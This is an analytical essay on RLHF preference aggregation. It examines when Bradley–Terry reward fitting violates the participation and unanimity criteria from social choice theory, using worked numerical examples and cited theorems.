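Careless raters are a different case, because their labels don't express their preferences. If someone who prefers A clicks on B by mistake and B wins, that isn't a failure of the pooling rule. Other raters may have no preference to express. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of behavioral research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion, or made up a preference on the spot. In the paper's tests on two datasets, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict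 on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore change many results, but this figure doesn't count no-show paradoxes, because that would require knowing that the excluded raters preferred the results without their own answers.

Honest raters can also be wrong more often than right. Suppose three raters independently choose between two responses, and each picks the correct one with probability 80%. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two raters who are each right only 40% of the time lowers this to 77.3%. A majority vote between two responses always satisfies participation, so satisfying the criterion does not guarantee that adding raters will make the result more accurate.

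### Are raters owed participation?

Brandt and colleagues consider the participation criterion clearly desirable in "any context with voluntary participation". Many raters label responses as a job, so the case for applying the criterion to them is less obvious than it is for citizens. The strength of that case depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have.

In the first role, raters extend the designers' judgment by answering as the designers would, so the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. The InstructGPT team, for instance, used 75% agreement with its own judgments as a soft threshold for selecting raters. Such raters have no interest of their own for the criterion to protect, but the designers do. If a rater correctly labels A as the better response and this makes A lose, the designers have paid for data that hurts their own aim. They could still reasonably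 accept an occasional failure of this kind from a rule that otherwise reproduces their judgments more accurately.

Raters may instead supply evidence. On a factual question, such as the right dose of a medicine, the goal is a true pooled answer, and a sound statistical method can fail participation. If each pairwise judgment is correct with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that makes the observed judgments most likely. But with four alternatives, every rule that always picks a Kemeny winner fails participation once there can be four voters. When raters supply evidence, such a failure does not by itself wrong a rater or show that the inference was bad.

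Raters' labels can also be evidence of what a community prefers. The raters then, like poll respondents, represent people who never label anything. If the pooling method violates the participation criterion, adding labels from more members of a group could move the model away from what that group wants. The group would then have reason to complain, even if the individual raters are indifferent.

The criterion matters most if raters have authority. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A legislature would be hard to defend if its members sometimes got a worse result by turning up and voting honestly. But Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has authority just from being a rater. For raters to have authority, the pool has to be random or representative, and the designers probably have to consent to its authority. This makes the group version of participation at least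 as important as the individual one.

A single dataset can involve all three roles. Coyne recommends extension for matters of style, evidence for factual accuracy, and authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. The same pooling rule could be acceptable for style and hard to justify for political controversies.

### Withheld and misreported labels

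When a pooling method fails the participation criterion, a rater who cares about the result may have a reason to stay away. Raters may also have reasons to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for pooling diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no rater cares about.

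Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a strategyproof method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Their model does not cover abstention, because every rater in it labels a fixed set of comparisons.

Raters might also skip some pairs and label others, which participation does not cover if it compares only a complete ballot with none. In the earlier example, three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, and B wins the Borda count by 7–6. If two of the three leave the pair of B and C blank, B's total falls to 5 and A wins. (A Bradley–Terry fit treats missing labels differently from a simple count.)

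One reply is that paid raters seldom know or care what happens to their labels. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behavior less pressing in RLHF because there are so many alternatives and the output is a score. They cite research on classifiers in which about 10% of raters had to coordinate to change the output substantially. Conitzer and colleagues agree that people have less incentive to manipulate a vote when they don't know the rule or one another's preferences. But they warn that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance, just as they can't guarantee computer security through obscurity.

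How much paid raters know and care is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by project. The reply is weaker for a public consultation meant to give people a say. It is also weaker when a few people supply most of the labels, because each has more influence on the result.

The reply addresses only the incentive to withhold or misreport labels. Raters who label honestly and never learn the result can still cause the response they prefer to lose.

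## Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to all labels

The usual way to train a reward model is to fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's labels. Whether this can hurt an honest rater depends mostly on how evenly the labels cover the pairs of responses.

The simplest case to study is one where each response to a prompt has its own free score, which the fit can change without changing any other. Real reward models don't work this way, because their scores depend on shared parameters. But if an honest rater can lose out even here, the neural network isn't to blame. (The worked examples below use invented tallies and don't come from any real dataset.)

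### Equal labelling gives the Borda ranking

Write n(y, z) for the number of labels on the pair y and z, and W(y) for the number of labels that y won. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, this means that

sum over z of n(y, z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = W(y)

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for y. So the fit reproduces each response's total wins, even when it can't reproduce the tallies for each pair. Take the five raters from the first section, three of whom ranked A, B, C and two B, C, A. If we set A's score to 0, the fit gives B 0.31 and C −1.24. These scores predict 2.1 wins for A over B and 3.9 over C, for a total of 6. The true tallies are 3 and 3, which also add up to 6.

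Now suppose that n raters each label every pair once. W(y) is then the Borda count of y. Divide both sides by n and add one half, which is what σ gives when a response meets itself. The condition becomes

f(r(y)) = W(y)/n + 1/2, where f(t) = sum over all responses z of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score, so the two rankings are identical.

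Halpern and colleagues trace the condition on total wins back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Several authors rediscovered it, mostly while assuming that the Bradley–Terry model had produced the data. The theorem holds without that assumption, even when raters disagree in ways that no set of scores could explain, which is why it matters for RLHF.

The participation result then follows from the points proof, with wins as the points. A new rater who prefers A to B and labels every pair once gives A at least one more win than B. If the fit ranked A above B before, it still does after adding the new labels, so these labels can't replace the top response with one the rater likes less.

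The theorem needs a finite set of best scores, which doesn't always exist. If a response wins every comparison, its fitted score grows without limit, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. A finite fit exists only if every response can be reached from every other by following labels from the preferred response to the rejected one. Developers can avoid this problem by penalizing large scores, for example by adding a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores. This adds λ · r(y) to the left side of the condition, and the left side still increases with r(y). The penalized scores therefore also follow the Borda ranking, as long as the labelling is equal.

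The choice of the logistic function matters more. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal cumulative curve instead, and its fit doesn't simply match total wins. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) tested merging two datasets whose separate fits both rank A above B. With three alternatives and equally many comparisons on every pair, the merged Thurstone–Mosteller fit ranked B above A in about 1.5% of cases. A Bradley–Terry fit can't do this under the same condition, because Borda totals add up when datasets are merged.

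The drawback is that the fitted reward can rank a response above one that a majority prefers. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled three-way tallies in which the majorities formed a clear ranking, and the Bradley–Terry fit departed from that ranking 16.6% of the time. Because they sampled all such tallies uniformly, this isn't an estimate for real raters. By Moulin's theorem, any rule that satisfies participation must sometimes depart from the majorities in this way when there are four or more responses.

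### The gap can shrink while the order holds

Equal labelling protects the order of two responses but not the distance between them. Suppose nine raters rank C, A, B and one ranks B, A, C. C leads A, A leads B, and C leads B, each by 9–1. The fit puts A 1.63 above B and 1.63 below C.

An eleventh rater now joins with the ranking A, B, C. This improves A's tally against B from 9–1 to 10–1, yet the fitted gap between them falls from 1.63 to 1.45. Adding the rater's three labels one at a time shows why:

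| Labels included | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| First ten raters only | 1.63 |
| Add A over B | 1.73 |
| Add A over C | 1.82 |
| Add B over C | 1.45 |

The fit already gave A an 84% chance of beating B, so the label for A over B added little information. At that point, the fit gave B only about a 5% chance of beating C, so the label for B over C raised B's score a lot. Because A's score partly depends on B's, it also rose, but by less.

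Whether the rater loses out depends on what the trained model produces. With β = 1 and a reference policy that makes all three responses equally likely, the policies are as follows:

| Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 15.8% | 3.1% | 81.1% |
| Plus one who ranks A, B, C | 26.3% | 6.1% | 67.6% |
| Plus one who ranks A, C, B instead | 22.0% | 3.5% | 74.5% |

The rater who ranks A first, B second and C third clearly gains. Their favorite becomes more likely and their last choice becomes less likely. The only change against their preferences is that the ratio of A to B falls from 5.1 to 4.3. A developer who tested only the reward gap would report a failure, even though this rater has no reason to object to the result.

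A rater who ranks the responses A, C, B has a better case for complaint, because joining makes B, their last choice, slightly more likely. If they value A at 100, C at 99 and B at 0, joining lowers the policy's expected value to them from 96.1 to 95.8. The loss is small and occurs only if the rater is almost indifferent between A and C, but it shows that equal labelling doesn't guarantee every honest rater a better policy.

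### A rater who labels only one pair

Raters seldom label every pair. Suppose that A beats C by 6–4, B beats C by 7–5, and nobody has compared A with B. Noothigattu and colleagues show that if raters have compared a response with only one other, and each has beaten the other at least once, the fitted probability that it wins equals its observed share of wins. So if C's score is 0, A's is ln(6/4) = 0.405 and B's is ln(7/5) = 0.336, which ranks A first.

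A new rater joins who ranks A above B and B above C, and the developer asks them only about B and C. They choose B. The tally becomes 8–5 and B's score rises to ln(8/5) = 0.470. B overtakes A, so the rater's honest label has made their favorite lose.

With the same β and reference policy as before, A's probability falls from 38.5% to 36.6%, B's rises from 35.9% to 39.0%, and C's falls from 25.6% to 24.4%. The rater, who ranks A first and C last, is worse off under the new policy if B's value to them is less than 60% of the way from C's to A's.

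If the developer had also asked about A and C, the rater would have chosen A. A's tally would have become 7–4 and its score 0.560, enough to stay ahead. The harm comes from the developer's choice of question, which the rater can't control. The result passes the narrow version of participation described earlier, because B rose against C, but it fails the strict version and positive involvement.

The case is relevant to RLHF because many projects ask each rater about only one pair of responses to a prompt. It also arises in leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such leaderboards pool votes with the same kind of fit. A user who prefers model A may see only B and C, and an honest vote for B could put B above A.

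### A full ballot can fail too

It would be convenient if the problem disappeared whenever raters labelled everything. It doesn't, because the earlier labels may be uneven. Suppose there are five responses, and an eleventh-hour addition, B, has very few labels. One more rater joins with the ranking A, B, C, D, E and labels all ten pairs:

| Pairs | Tally before | Tally after |
|---|---|---|
| A against each of C, D and E | 600–400 | 601–400 |
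| C, D and E against one another | 500–500 | 501–500 for the one the rater prefers |
| B against each of C, D and E | 1–1 | 2–1 |
| A against B | None | 1–0 |

Before the rater joins, A's score is 0.405 and the other four are at 0. Afterwards, C, D and E stay within about 0.001 of zero, and A rises to 0.408. B has now won six labels, two each against C, D and E, so its score b must satisfy

6 = 9σ(b) + σ(b − a)

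where a is A's score. If b were equal to a, the right side would be about 5.91. That is too low, so b must be higher than a. The solution is about 0.447, which puts B on top.

This rater ranked A first and labelled every pair, including A over B. A would have won without their labels but loses with them. This violates the participation criterion and the weaker criterion of positive involvement.

Adding more raters with the same views worsens the result at first and improves it only later. Suppose 100 of them join, all with the ranking A, B, C, D, E. A then leads B by 100–0 in direct comparisons, but the fit gives B a score of about 1.26 and A only about 0.65.

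One can find exactly when A recovers. Let k be the number of new raters, and suppose that A and B are tied. Let S be the sum of their common chances of beating C, D and E. Matching total wins for each of them gives

(1000 + k) · S + k/2 = 1800 + 4k

(2 + k) · S + k/2 = 3 + 3k

Eliminating S leaves k² − 696k + 600 = 0, with solutions at about 0.86 and 695.1. A and B tie only at these values, so B leads for every whole number of new raters from 1 to 695. A returns to the top only when the 696th joins. The group version of participation therefore also fails for a large group whose members agree completely.

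This can still happen under looser versions of the Borda theorem. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for pairs drawn independently from one distribution over responses, where some responses may come up more often than others. The fit then ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn response. The data fit that pattern if B also starts with a 1–1 tally against A, so that every pair that includes B has two labels and every other pair has 1,000. After the same single rater joins, B's score is still about 0.44 and A's is about 0.41.

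The theorem holds in this case, but the proof of participation fails because it relied on adding up wins, whereas the fit now compares averages. One more win raises B's share of the wins against C from one half to two thirds, but raises A's share against C only from 60% to 60.04%. The same ballot affects B much more than A because few people had judged B before.

### Why the harm comes from other pairs

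The rater's labels for A did not cause A to lose. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that adding a label for A over Y never lowers A's score or raises Y's score relative to any other response. They call this "a kind of participation incentive", because a person asked about two alternatives can only move the scores in the intended direction. Bareilles and colleagues prove a similar result for free scores and a wider family of losses. They add that the chosen response can't become less likely if the policy's probabilities depend on the scores in the usual way.

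That incentive applies only to the question a rater answers. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C also wants A to stay above B when they answer a question about B and C.

The difference is easier to see if we treat the comparisons as an electrical circuit. Each response is a point in the circuit, and a connection joins every two responses that raters have compared. The connection's conductance is n · p · (1 − p), where n is the number of labels for the pair and p is the fitted chance that one response beats the other. It therefore conducts better when the pair has more labels and when p is closer to one half. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which builds on earlier work.

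Now add a label for A over Y with a very small weight, ε. The scores move as voltages would if a small current entered the circuit at A and left at Y. The voltage is highest where the current enters and lowest where it leaves, so A rises at least as much as any other response. In numbers, the change in A's lead over any response Z is approximately

ε · σ(r(Y) − r(A)) · (R_AZ + R_AY − R_YZ) / 2

Here R_AZ is the effective resistance between A and Z, meaning the voltage difference when one unit of current flows in at A and out at Z. It depends on every route through the circuit, not only the direct connection. The factor σ(r(Y) − r(A)) is the probability the fit had given to the opposite answer, so surprising labels have more effect.

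Effective resistance obeys the triangle inequality, so the resistance between Y and Z is never more than the resistance from Y to A plus the resistance from A to Z. The bracket therefore can't be negative, and A's lead over any alternative can't shrink. Adding a label with full weight is equivalent to adding its weight in many tiny steps, none of which can lower A's lead, so the result holds for whole labels too.

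The same calculation for a label B over C gives this change in A's lead over B:

−ε · σ(r(C) − r(B)) · (R_AB + R_BC − R_AC) / 2

The triangle inequality implies that a label for B over C never helps A against B, and that it does no harm only when every chain of comparisons from A to C passes through B. In the example with one labelled pair, the only chain from A to B went through C, so R_AB was equal to R_AC + R_BC, and the bracket took its largest possible value given R_AC and R_BC.

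In the five-response example, A's connections to C, D and E have a total conductance of 720, while B's have 1.5. A label of the same strength therefore moves B roughly 480 times as far as it moves A. The rater's four labels for A have little effect, and their three labels for B over C, D and E determine the result.

Conflicts of this kind are weaker when the data are balanced. If three responses have about the same reward and every pair has the same number of labels, a label for A over C widens A's lead over B by as much as a label for B over C narrows it. A direct label for A over B has twice that effect, so the rater's three labels together widen A's lead over B.

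This also suggests that having raters pick only their favorite from a list would protect first choices on any data. Every label a rater produces then has that favorite as the winner, so adding these labels cannot lower its reward relative to any other response. The fit therefore satisfies positive involvement however uneven the earlier labels are. The Community Alignment dataset recorded choices of this form.

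Participation can still fail for the rater's lower choices. Suppose B leads A by 3–2 and C leads A by 700–500, with no labels comparing B and C. If A's score is 0, B's is 0.405 and C's is 0.336, so B wins. A rater who ranks the responses A, B, C then picks A as the best of the three. B's tally against A becomes 3–3, which lowers B's score to 0. C's tally becomes 700–501, which hardly changes C's score, so C now wins. The rater's favorite wasn't winning before, but the winner has changed from their second choice to their last.

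### Is B's rise a mistake?

A statistician could defend each of these results. A label preferring B to C is evidence that B is good. When nobody has compared A with B, their records against C are the only way to compare them. The new label improves B's record, so ignoring it would throw away information.

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example where this defense is convincing. In one dataset, raters prefer A to C by 6–4 and C to B by 100–1. In another, they prefer A to C by 6–4 and B to A by 100–1. A's fitted reward is 0.405 higher than C's in each dataset alone. When the datasets are merged, C's is about 3.9 higher than A's, because C beats B and B beats A, each by 100–1. Noothigattu and colleagues call the fit's behavior "perfectly sensible". Two narrow wins for A over C shouldn't outweigh so much evidence the other way.

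*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) also supports the defense. It proves that with four or more items, no ranking method can meet both of two conditions on all data. The first is that comparisons between other items don't affect the order of A and B. The second, self-consistency, is that an item ranks above another if it does just as well against stronger opponents. The two conditions are compatible when every pair has been compared the same number of times.

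The Bradley–Terry fit is self-consistent. If two responses win equally often but one faces stronger opponents, that one needs a higher score for its predicted wins to match its real ones. So when the data are uneven, the fit has to let other comparisons affect how two responses rank against each other. *On the aggregation of incomplete preferences* (Csató, 2017) proves that self-consistency also conflicts with the requirement that merging two datasets preserve any order they share. This conflict, too, disappears if the datasets have the same pattern of comparisons.

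These theorems don't mention participation, so they don't prove that every self-consistent method will hurt some honest rater. But changing the formula may not help. The least squares method, which fits the average margin on each pair, is also self-consistent. In the example with one labelled pair, it gives A a score of 0.20 and raises B's from 0.17 to 0.23, so B overtakes A again. González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, tested ranking methods against a list of desirable properties and found the Bradley–Terry fit to be one of the best.

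Scoring responses by total wins minus losses would avoid the failure with five responses, because a full ballot from a rater who prefers A to B adds more to A's total than to B's, whatever the earlier data. But this method ignores the strength of opponents and favors responses that happen to have many labels. Csató gives the example of chess tournaments where players don't all meet one another, and those who face weaker opponents can collect points more easily. The method also fails the strict test when a rater labels only B and C, since B's total rises and A's doesn't.

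This defense is weaker if raters want different things, because it then matters who supplied the label for B over C. In the example with 100 new raters, nearly all the data on B comes from people who put A above B, while the data on A comes mostly from other people, who liked A less. The fit compares B's standing with one group to A's standing with another, so it ranks B higher even though everyone who compared the two directly chose A.

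The defense is therefore strongest when raters supply evidence about a factual question. It is weak if each rater has a claim to influence the outcome, because the inference drawn from a rater's preference for B over C contradicts a preference that the rater holds and may have stated.

Even on purely statistical grounds, there is little support for choosing B with confidence. Han and colleagues show that, with enough data and suitable coverage, the error in a fitted gap is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of an effective resistance. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) finds that the error of the best possible method also grows with the square root of the network's resistance, apart from logarithmic factors.

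Applying this roughly to the small example with one labelled pair gives a standard error of about 0.87 for A's original lead of 0.07. In the example with five responses, the standard error after the rater joins is about 0.65, and B's lead is 0.04. In both cases, we can't tell from the data which response is better. But ordinary reward training passes on the score without its uncertainty, and a large β can turn a tiny lead into a strong preference in the policy.

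### What balance, priors and more labels can do

The most reliable remedy is to have everyone who rates a prompt see the same responses and label every pair. The Borda theorem then applies, so adding a rater's honest labels cannot reverse the order of two responses against that rater's own preference. A rater who ranks the responses, as InstructGPT's raters did, produces all of those labels at once, so the main extra work would be having several people rank the same list. Adding a new response later makes the labelling unequal unless earlier raters come back to judge it.

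Choosing pairs at random helps less. It prevents a developer from systematically asking A's supporters about other responses, but an individual rater may still receive only the pair B and C. Independent draws also don't protect a rater if some responses come up far less often than others, as the case with two labels on each of B's pairs showed.

Balanced sampling also benefits users' average welfare. Gölz and colleagues compare the average value that users get from a trained policy with the best they could have had under the same limit on drift from the reference policy. The possible loss for RLHF can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices reflect their preferences, even when developers draw the two responses in a pair independently, and it has no upper limit when the choice of one response affects which other response appears with it.

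Developers sometimes have good reasons to weight responses unequally. Near-copies of the same answer can distort a Borda ranking, because a response gets a win for every copy it beats. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded groups. Participation still holds if the weights depend only on the responses, not on the labels, and every rater labels each pair once. A rater who prefers A to B then always adds more weighted wins to A than to B, so the points argument works as before.

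A prior, or a penalty on large scores, pulls scores toward zero, especially for responses with few labels. In the example with five responses, suppose we add half the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which is equivalent to a standard normal prior on each score. After the rater with the ranking A, B, C, D, E joins, A still scores about 0.05 higher than B. If a second rater joins with the same ranking, B scores about 0.13 higher than A, so the paradox appears with the second rater instead of the first. A stronger prior would delay the reversal further, but it would also shrink real differences between responses.

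Collecting more labels reduces the influence of any one person. If we multiply the tallies in the example with one labelled pair by 100, A leads C by 600–400 and B leads C by 700–500. One extra label for B then raises its score by only about 0.001, and it takes 51 such labels for B to overtake A. But more data doesn't help if the number of new raters grows in proportion. If 100 people who rank A, B, C join and label only the pair B and C, B leads C by 800–500 and wins with the same score of 0.470 as before.

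The effect of extra labels depends on which pairs they compare. Direct comparisons between A and B lower the resistance between them, which makes it harder for labels on other pairs to widen the gap between their scores. Han and colleagues prove that the fit can recover all the true scores even when some pairs have far more labels than others, provided that every pair's chance of being compared is somewhat larger than (log n)²/n, where n is the number of responses. Their theorem assumes that one set of true scores exists. When raters disagree, no such scores exist, and more labels can only make the fit settle on a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer chose and whom they asked.

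## Reward models that share parameters across responses and prompts

In the last section, every response had its own score, so a label on one prompt couldn't affect the scores on another. Developers can't train a useful reward model that way, because it has to score responses during policy training that no rater has seen, and separate scores for the rated responses contain no information about those.

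Instead, developers start from a language model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the popular design. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a thin final layer turns the features into one score. The reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), for instance, consist of Llama-3-8B with one extra layer. If the final layer is linear, the reward is

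r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_d · φ_d(x, y)

where the φ's are the features and the w's are weights. Every rater's labels, on every prompt, determine the same weights. (Training usually changes the features too, which ties the scores together in more complicated ways.)

With shared weights, the fit reproduces the total amount of each feature in the responses that raters chose. Free scores are the special case where each response has its own feature, so the fit reproduces each response's total wins.

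The features also limit which rankings are possible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can rank them in that order or in reverse, but it cannot produce the other four rankings, so the middle response can never come first.

### One length weight for every prompt

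Length is a realistic example of a shared feature. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH data and found a strong correlation between score and length.

Suppose the reward is w times the response's length, and each prompt has two responses, one a unit longer than the other. Raters have given nine labels, five for the longer response and four for the shorter. Fitting the model to these labels gives w = ln(5/4), or about 0.22, so the longer response gets the higher reward on every prompt.

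A new rater labels four prompts, preferring the longer response on prompt 1, which asks for a medical explanation, and the shorter one on the other three. The tally becomes 6–7 and w becomes ln(6/7), about −0.15. The shorter response now gets the higher reward on every prompt, including prompt 1. If the rater had labelled only prompt 1, w would have risen to 0.41.

On prompt 1 alone, this violates participation, because the rater's preferred response won without them and loses with them. But the rater now gets the response they prefer on three of the four prompts instead of one. With β = 1 and a reference policy that makes both responses equally likely, the chance of the longer response falls from 55.6% to 46.2% on each prompt. If users send the four prompts equally often, the rater loses overall only if prompt 1 matters more to them than the other three combined, and their labels don't record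 how much each prompt matters to them.

Applying the participation criterion to each prompt separately would be too strict here. If a rater prefers longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others, and their labels reverse the sign of w, they get a worse result on the prompts where they agreed with the old sign. A rule could avoid this only by never letting such a rater change the sign, which would deny them influence.

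But some of these trades are bad for the rater. A label has more effect on w when the two responses differ more in length. Suppose the new rater prefers the longer response on three prompts where the difference is one unit, and the shorter one on a fourth prompt where the difference is five units. Adding these labels lowers w from 0.22 to −0.05. If the trained model always gives the response with the highest reward, the rater now gets their preferred response on only one of the four prompts, down from three before their labels were added.

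A softer policy changes this result. With β = 1, the expected number of prompts on which the rater gets their choice rises slightly, from 1.91 to 2.03, because the fourth prompt shifts so far in their favor. With β = 5, it falls from 2.26 to 2.09.

### Losing a preference that every rater shares

A linear reward can even reverse a preference that all raters share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who each rank all responses by a linear reward with their own weights. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires the fitted reward to score y above z if every rater prefers y to z. Free scores satisfy unanimity under equal labelling because they follow the Borda ranking. The paper proves that linear rewards can violate unanimity under the logistic loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

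Their counterexample has two features and two kinds of rater. The majority have the weights (1, 1), so they want more of both features. The rest have the weights (−1, 0), so they want less of the first feature and don't care about the second. The three responses have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority rank them in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. The best logistic fit to these rankings puts a positive weight on the first feature and none on the second.

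Now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of the response at (0, 0) sits at (−ε, 2ε), where ε is tiny. Everyone prefers it to the original, the majority because it gains more of the second feature than it loses of the first, and the rest because it has less of the first. But near-copies hardly change the fit, which still rewards almost only the first feature, so the copy scores below the original. (The printed proof raises the copy by less than ε, in which case raters with the weights (1, 1) would prefer the original. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses 2ε, and Nasipuri and colleagues also note a correctable error in the proof.)

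An invented example with the same two kinds of rater shows that the failure carries over to RLHF, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Call the features detail and warmth, and suppose three raters each label the same 201 prompts, with two responses per prompt:

| Prompts | First response, compared with the second | Two raters who want detail and warmth | One rater who wants less detail |
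|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 unit more detail | Prefer the first | Prefers the second |
| 100 | 1 unit more detail, 1 unit more warmth | Prefer the first | Prefers the second |
| 1 | 1 unit less detail, 2 units more warmth | Prefer the first | Prefers the first |

The fit gives detail a weight of 0.61 and warmth a weight of 0.13. On the last prompt, the response that all three raters prefer scores 0.35 below the other. The tally is 2–1 on each of the 200 disputed prompts, whether or not the more detailed response is also warmer, so warmth looks almost irrelevant, and one unanimous prompt isn't enough to change that.

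A better linear reward exists, so the linear model is not too simple for this case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that a weighted average of raters' linear utilities is linear in the same features. The average of these three raters' weights is 1/3 for detail and 2/3 for warmth. A reward with these weights orders all 200 disputed pairs as the fit does, but orders the last pair correctly.

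An average of raters' utilities always respects a unanimous preference. It also satisfies participation, because a new rater who prefers y to z adds a positive amount to y's total lead over z. But a label records which response a rater preferred but not by how much, so developers don't know the utilities they would need to average.

Rawat simulated the counterexample of Ge and colleagues with noisy labels, a 60–40 split between the two kinds of rater, and between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. The Bradley–Terry fit violated unanimity more often as the data grew, and in all 30 runs at 2,000 comparisons. A rule that Ge and colleagues built to enforce unanimity never violated it. However, the two methods most often put the same response first, which was equally bad for the worse-off group. The violations reversed two nearly identical responses near the bottom of the ranking.

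### From unanimity to participation

These unanimity failures imply failures of participation. Suppose every rater prefers y to z, but the fit to all their labels scores z above y. The fit to one rater's labels alone scores y above z, so if the other raters are added one at a time, y must lose its lead at some step when the honest labels of a rater who prefers y are added.

The argument relies on two assumptions:

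- **Each rater's ranking must be linearly realisable**, which means that some linear reward produces it exactly.
- **The weights must have no size limit.** The fit to one rater's labels can then make the loss as small as it likes by scaling up weights that reproduce the rater's ranking. Any reward that misorders even one pair has a loss of at least log 2, so a good enough fit orders every pair correctly.

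*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example in which the size of the weights is limited. Its single rater cares mostly about the second feature, but in two of the three comparisons the responses differ almost entirely in the first. If the weight vector must have length one, the best fit puts nearly all of that length on the first feature and gets the third comparison wrong. Developers often restrict the weights, either with a penalty or by stopping training early. The argument must then start from a different group, one whose fit orders the pair correctly.

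In the example with 201 prompts, the reversal happens when the third rater joins, whichever of the three that is. Whether that rater gains or loses overall depends on their preferences. Suppose first that one rater of each kind has already labelled everything. The response that everyone prefers on the last prompt leads by 0.23, but it trails by 0.35 once the second rater who wants detail and warmth joins. That rater still does much better overall, because the response they prefer now wins on 200 of the 201 prompts, up from 101.

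If the rater who wants less detail joins last, the fit before they join agrees with the other two raters on everything, so the newcomer's preferred response wins on only the last prompt. After they join, it wins on none. If the trained model always gives the response with the highest reward, joining leaves this rater worse off, even counting every prompt.

In that case, the fit without the newcomer has no finite optimum, but the paradox doesn't depend on this. Suppose 80 raters want detail and warmth and one wants less detail. The response that everyone prefers on the last prompt leads by 0.27. After a second rater who wants less detail joins, that response trails by 0.49. Again, the newcomer goes from getting the response they prefer on one prompt to getting it on none. With β = 1, the newcomer would still gain on average, because their labels make the model slightly less likely to give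 detailed responses on the other 200 prompts. With β = 5, that gain nearly vanishes and the loss on the last prompt outweighs it.

Every rater in these examples labels every pair once. Equal labelling would have protected the raters if each response had its own free score, but it doesn't protect them here. Having more raters doesn't help either, because the fit depends only on the proportions of the two kinds of rater. The response that everyone prefers loses whenever raters who want detail and warmth make up between about 57% and 98% of the group.

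Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimous agreement becomes unlikely with many raters. They think the axiom fits better when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The participation criterion, however, applies even when raters disagree. In the length example, raters disagreed and the new rater still lost on prompt 1.

### Larger models and balanced data

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. In their example, two raters want more of the first feature and a third wants more of the second. All three prefer a response at (δ, δ), where δ is small and positive, to one at (0, 0). But the other responses force the best polynomial to stay close to minus the sum of the two features, so it gives (δ, δ) a lower reward than (0, 0).

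They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

In these proofs, the researchers choose the data after fixing the size of the model. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. If the set of responses is fixed instead, a flexible enough model can give each response its own score, and equal labelling then protects raters as before. Large reward models may come close to this flexibility on their training data, but the scores they give to responses that a policy writes later always depend on labels for other responses.

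The theorems also don't show how often violations occur with real data. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from a dataset that records each annotator's labels. A linear reward that they trained to avoid violations had 16.12% fewer violations of unanimity and majority agreement, counted together, than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit. So the ordinary fit does violate these axioms on real preferences, but the figure doesn't measure participation.

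Better-balanced data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They prove that if at least two raters have different directions of preference, unanimity holds when the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction.

For the logistic loss, participation holds under these conditions too. If t is the lead of the response that a rater chose, the loss for that label is

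log(1 + e^(−t)) = log(2 cosh(t/2)) − t/2

The first term on the right is the same whichever response the rater chose. With perfectly balanced arrows, its total depends only on the overall size of the weights w, not on their direction. The second term, summed over all of rater i's labels, is proportional to −w · uᵢ, where uᵢ is the rater's own weights scaled to length one. The loss is therefore lowest when w points in the direction of

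u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

provided this sum isn't zero. Each rater adds one arrow of equal length to the total. If y already leads z and the new rater prefers y, then y still leads, by the same argument as for points rules. This holds for every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody has labelled.

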